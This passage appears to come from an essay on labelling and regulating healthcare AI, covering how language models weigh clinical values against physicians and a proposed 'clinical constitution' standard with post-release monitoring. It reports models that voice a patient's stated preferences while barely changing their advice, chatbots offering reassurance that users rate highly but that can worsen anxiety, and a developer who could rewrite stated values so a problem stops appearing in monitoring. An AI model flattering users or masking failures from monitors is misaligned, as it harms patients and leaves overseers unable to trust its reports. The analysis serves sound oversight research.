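where p is how often they chose the first option and Δᵥ, from −2 to 2, is how much more that option favours the value than the other does. Suppose detaining a psychiatric patient serves the patient's interest and violates their autonomy, while discharge does the reverse. Someone who gives autonomy a weight of 1 and the patient's interest a weight of 0.5 gets a total of −2 + 1 = −1, and so would detain the patient about 27% of the time.

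Eight of the models had priorities within the range of individual physicians. The other four gave autonomy only 6% to 13% of the total weight, compared with 44% for the physicians as a group. The models mostly gave the same answer each time, whereas in 24 of the 50 cases no more than 70% of the physicians chose the same option. A hospital that relies on one model could therefore replace a range of medical opinion with a single view.

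However, the details of such a label may be unreliable. When other physicians marked the options again, the top-ranked value changed for six of the 12 models, and the full ranking of the four values changed for ten. The models' order by distance from the physicians changed much less. On this evidence, it would be reasonable to label a model as deciding differently from a particular group of doctors, but not as putting autonomy first. The study included no panel of patients or insurers, and its physicians came mainly from academic hospitals.

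A label also needs to show whether a tool changes its advice when a patient states a preference. In *The Value Sensitivity Gap*, Basu (2026) tested four models on two cases, adding patient statements such as "quality of life matters more to me than length of life". Every response acknowledged the patient's values, but the models' ratings of how aggressive their own advice was shifted by an average of only 0.5 to 1.1 points on a five-point scale, or 13% to 27% of the maximum shift. The paper also gives 3% to 7%, which does not match its other figures. This is a pilot, with only two cases and ratings by the models themselves, but it suggests that a phrase such as "given your wish to avoid side effects" is poor evidence that the wish affected the recommendation.

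Labels of this kind suit language models, which can read a case and answer it, but a sepsis score can't answer a question about tube feeding. The cases also wouldn't reveal that a back-pain model had learned from staff referrals, unless the label also had to state what the model was trained to predict.

### A clinical constitution

*Alignment Plausibility* starts earlier, with what developers should write down before they train a model. It focuses mainly on chatbots that people use for mental health support, where commercial pressure favours keeping users talking, but it proposes a standard for healthcare AI generally. The standard is modelled on how society supervises therapists. Developers would specify the system's values, train the system to follow them, and monitor it in use for signs that it has stopped.

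The values would come from a clinical constitution. AI companies already train models on preferences using constitutions, documents that set out how a model should behave. Instead of human experts, a second model judges which of two answers fits the document better. But the existing documents are too general for clinical work. For example, a person with health anxiety may ask a chatbot several times a day whether a mole is cancer. Reassurance looks helpful and the person will probably rate it highly, but a therapist would often withhold it because repeated reassurance can worsen the anxiety. A clinical constitution would have to include explicit guidance on cases like this.

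The health professions and people who have lived with the conditions would help to write it. It would allow for different schools of therapy and different cultures rather than impose a single set of values. This approach is sensible, but it postpones the hardest decisions, such as what the model should do when a patient wants reassurance that the professional code advises against.

A developer would use all this to argue to a regulator that a particular product is likely to do good for a particular use and population. The name comes from biological plausibility, the argument that a drug or device works through a known mechanism. Many plausible drugs fail in trials, so the comparison also shows the standard's limits. Bilal Mateen, who co-wrote the paper, also worked on the Nairobi trial, where mostly sound advice brought patients no detectable benefit. The proposal does call for evidence from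 before and after release as well as a good argument.

Most of what the standard requires does not exist yet. Nobody has written the constitution, and developers have few reliable ways to check whether training has instilled its values. The judging model is a proxy for the clinicians who would write the document. Current monitoring mainly detects crises such as suicide risk, and would miss a user who becomes dependent over months.

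The standard also leaves the choice of measures largely to the developer, though regulators could set minimum expectations. In the paper's example, a fictional therapy product called TheraGPT, the developer can respond to a problem found during monitoring by revising either the training or the stated values. Suppose monitoring shows that anxious users are coming back ten times a day for reassurance. The developer can retrain the model to hold back, or edit the constitution so that frequent reassurance counts as good support. That edit improves the constitution if therapists and patients ask for it after seeing that frequent reassurance helps some people. But if the developer makes it because retraining is expensive, the problem no longer shows up in monitoring even though users are as anxious as before.
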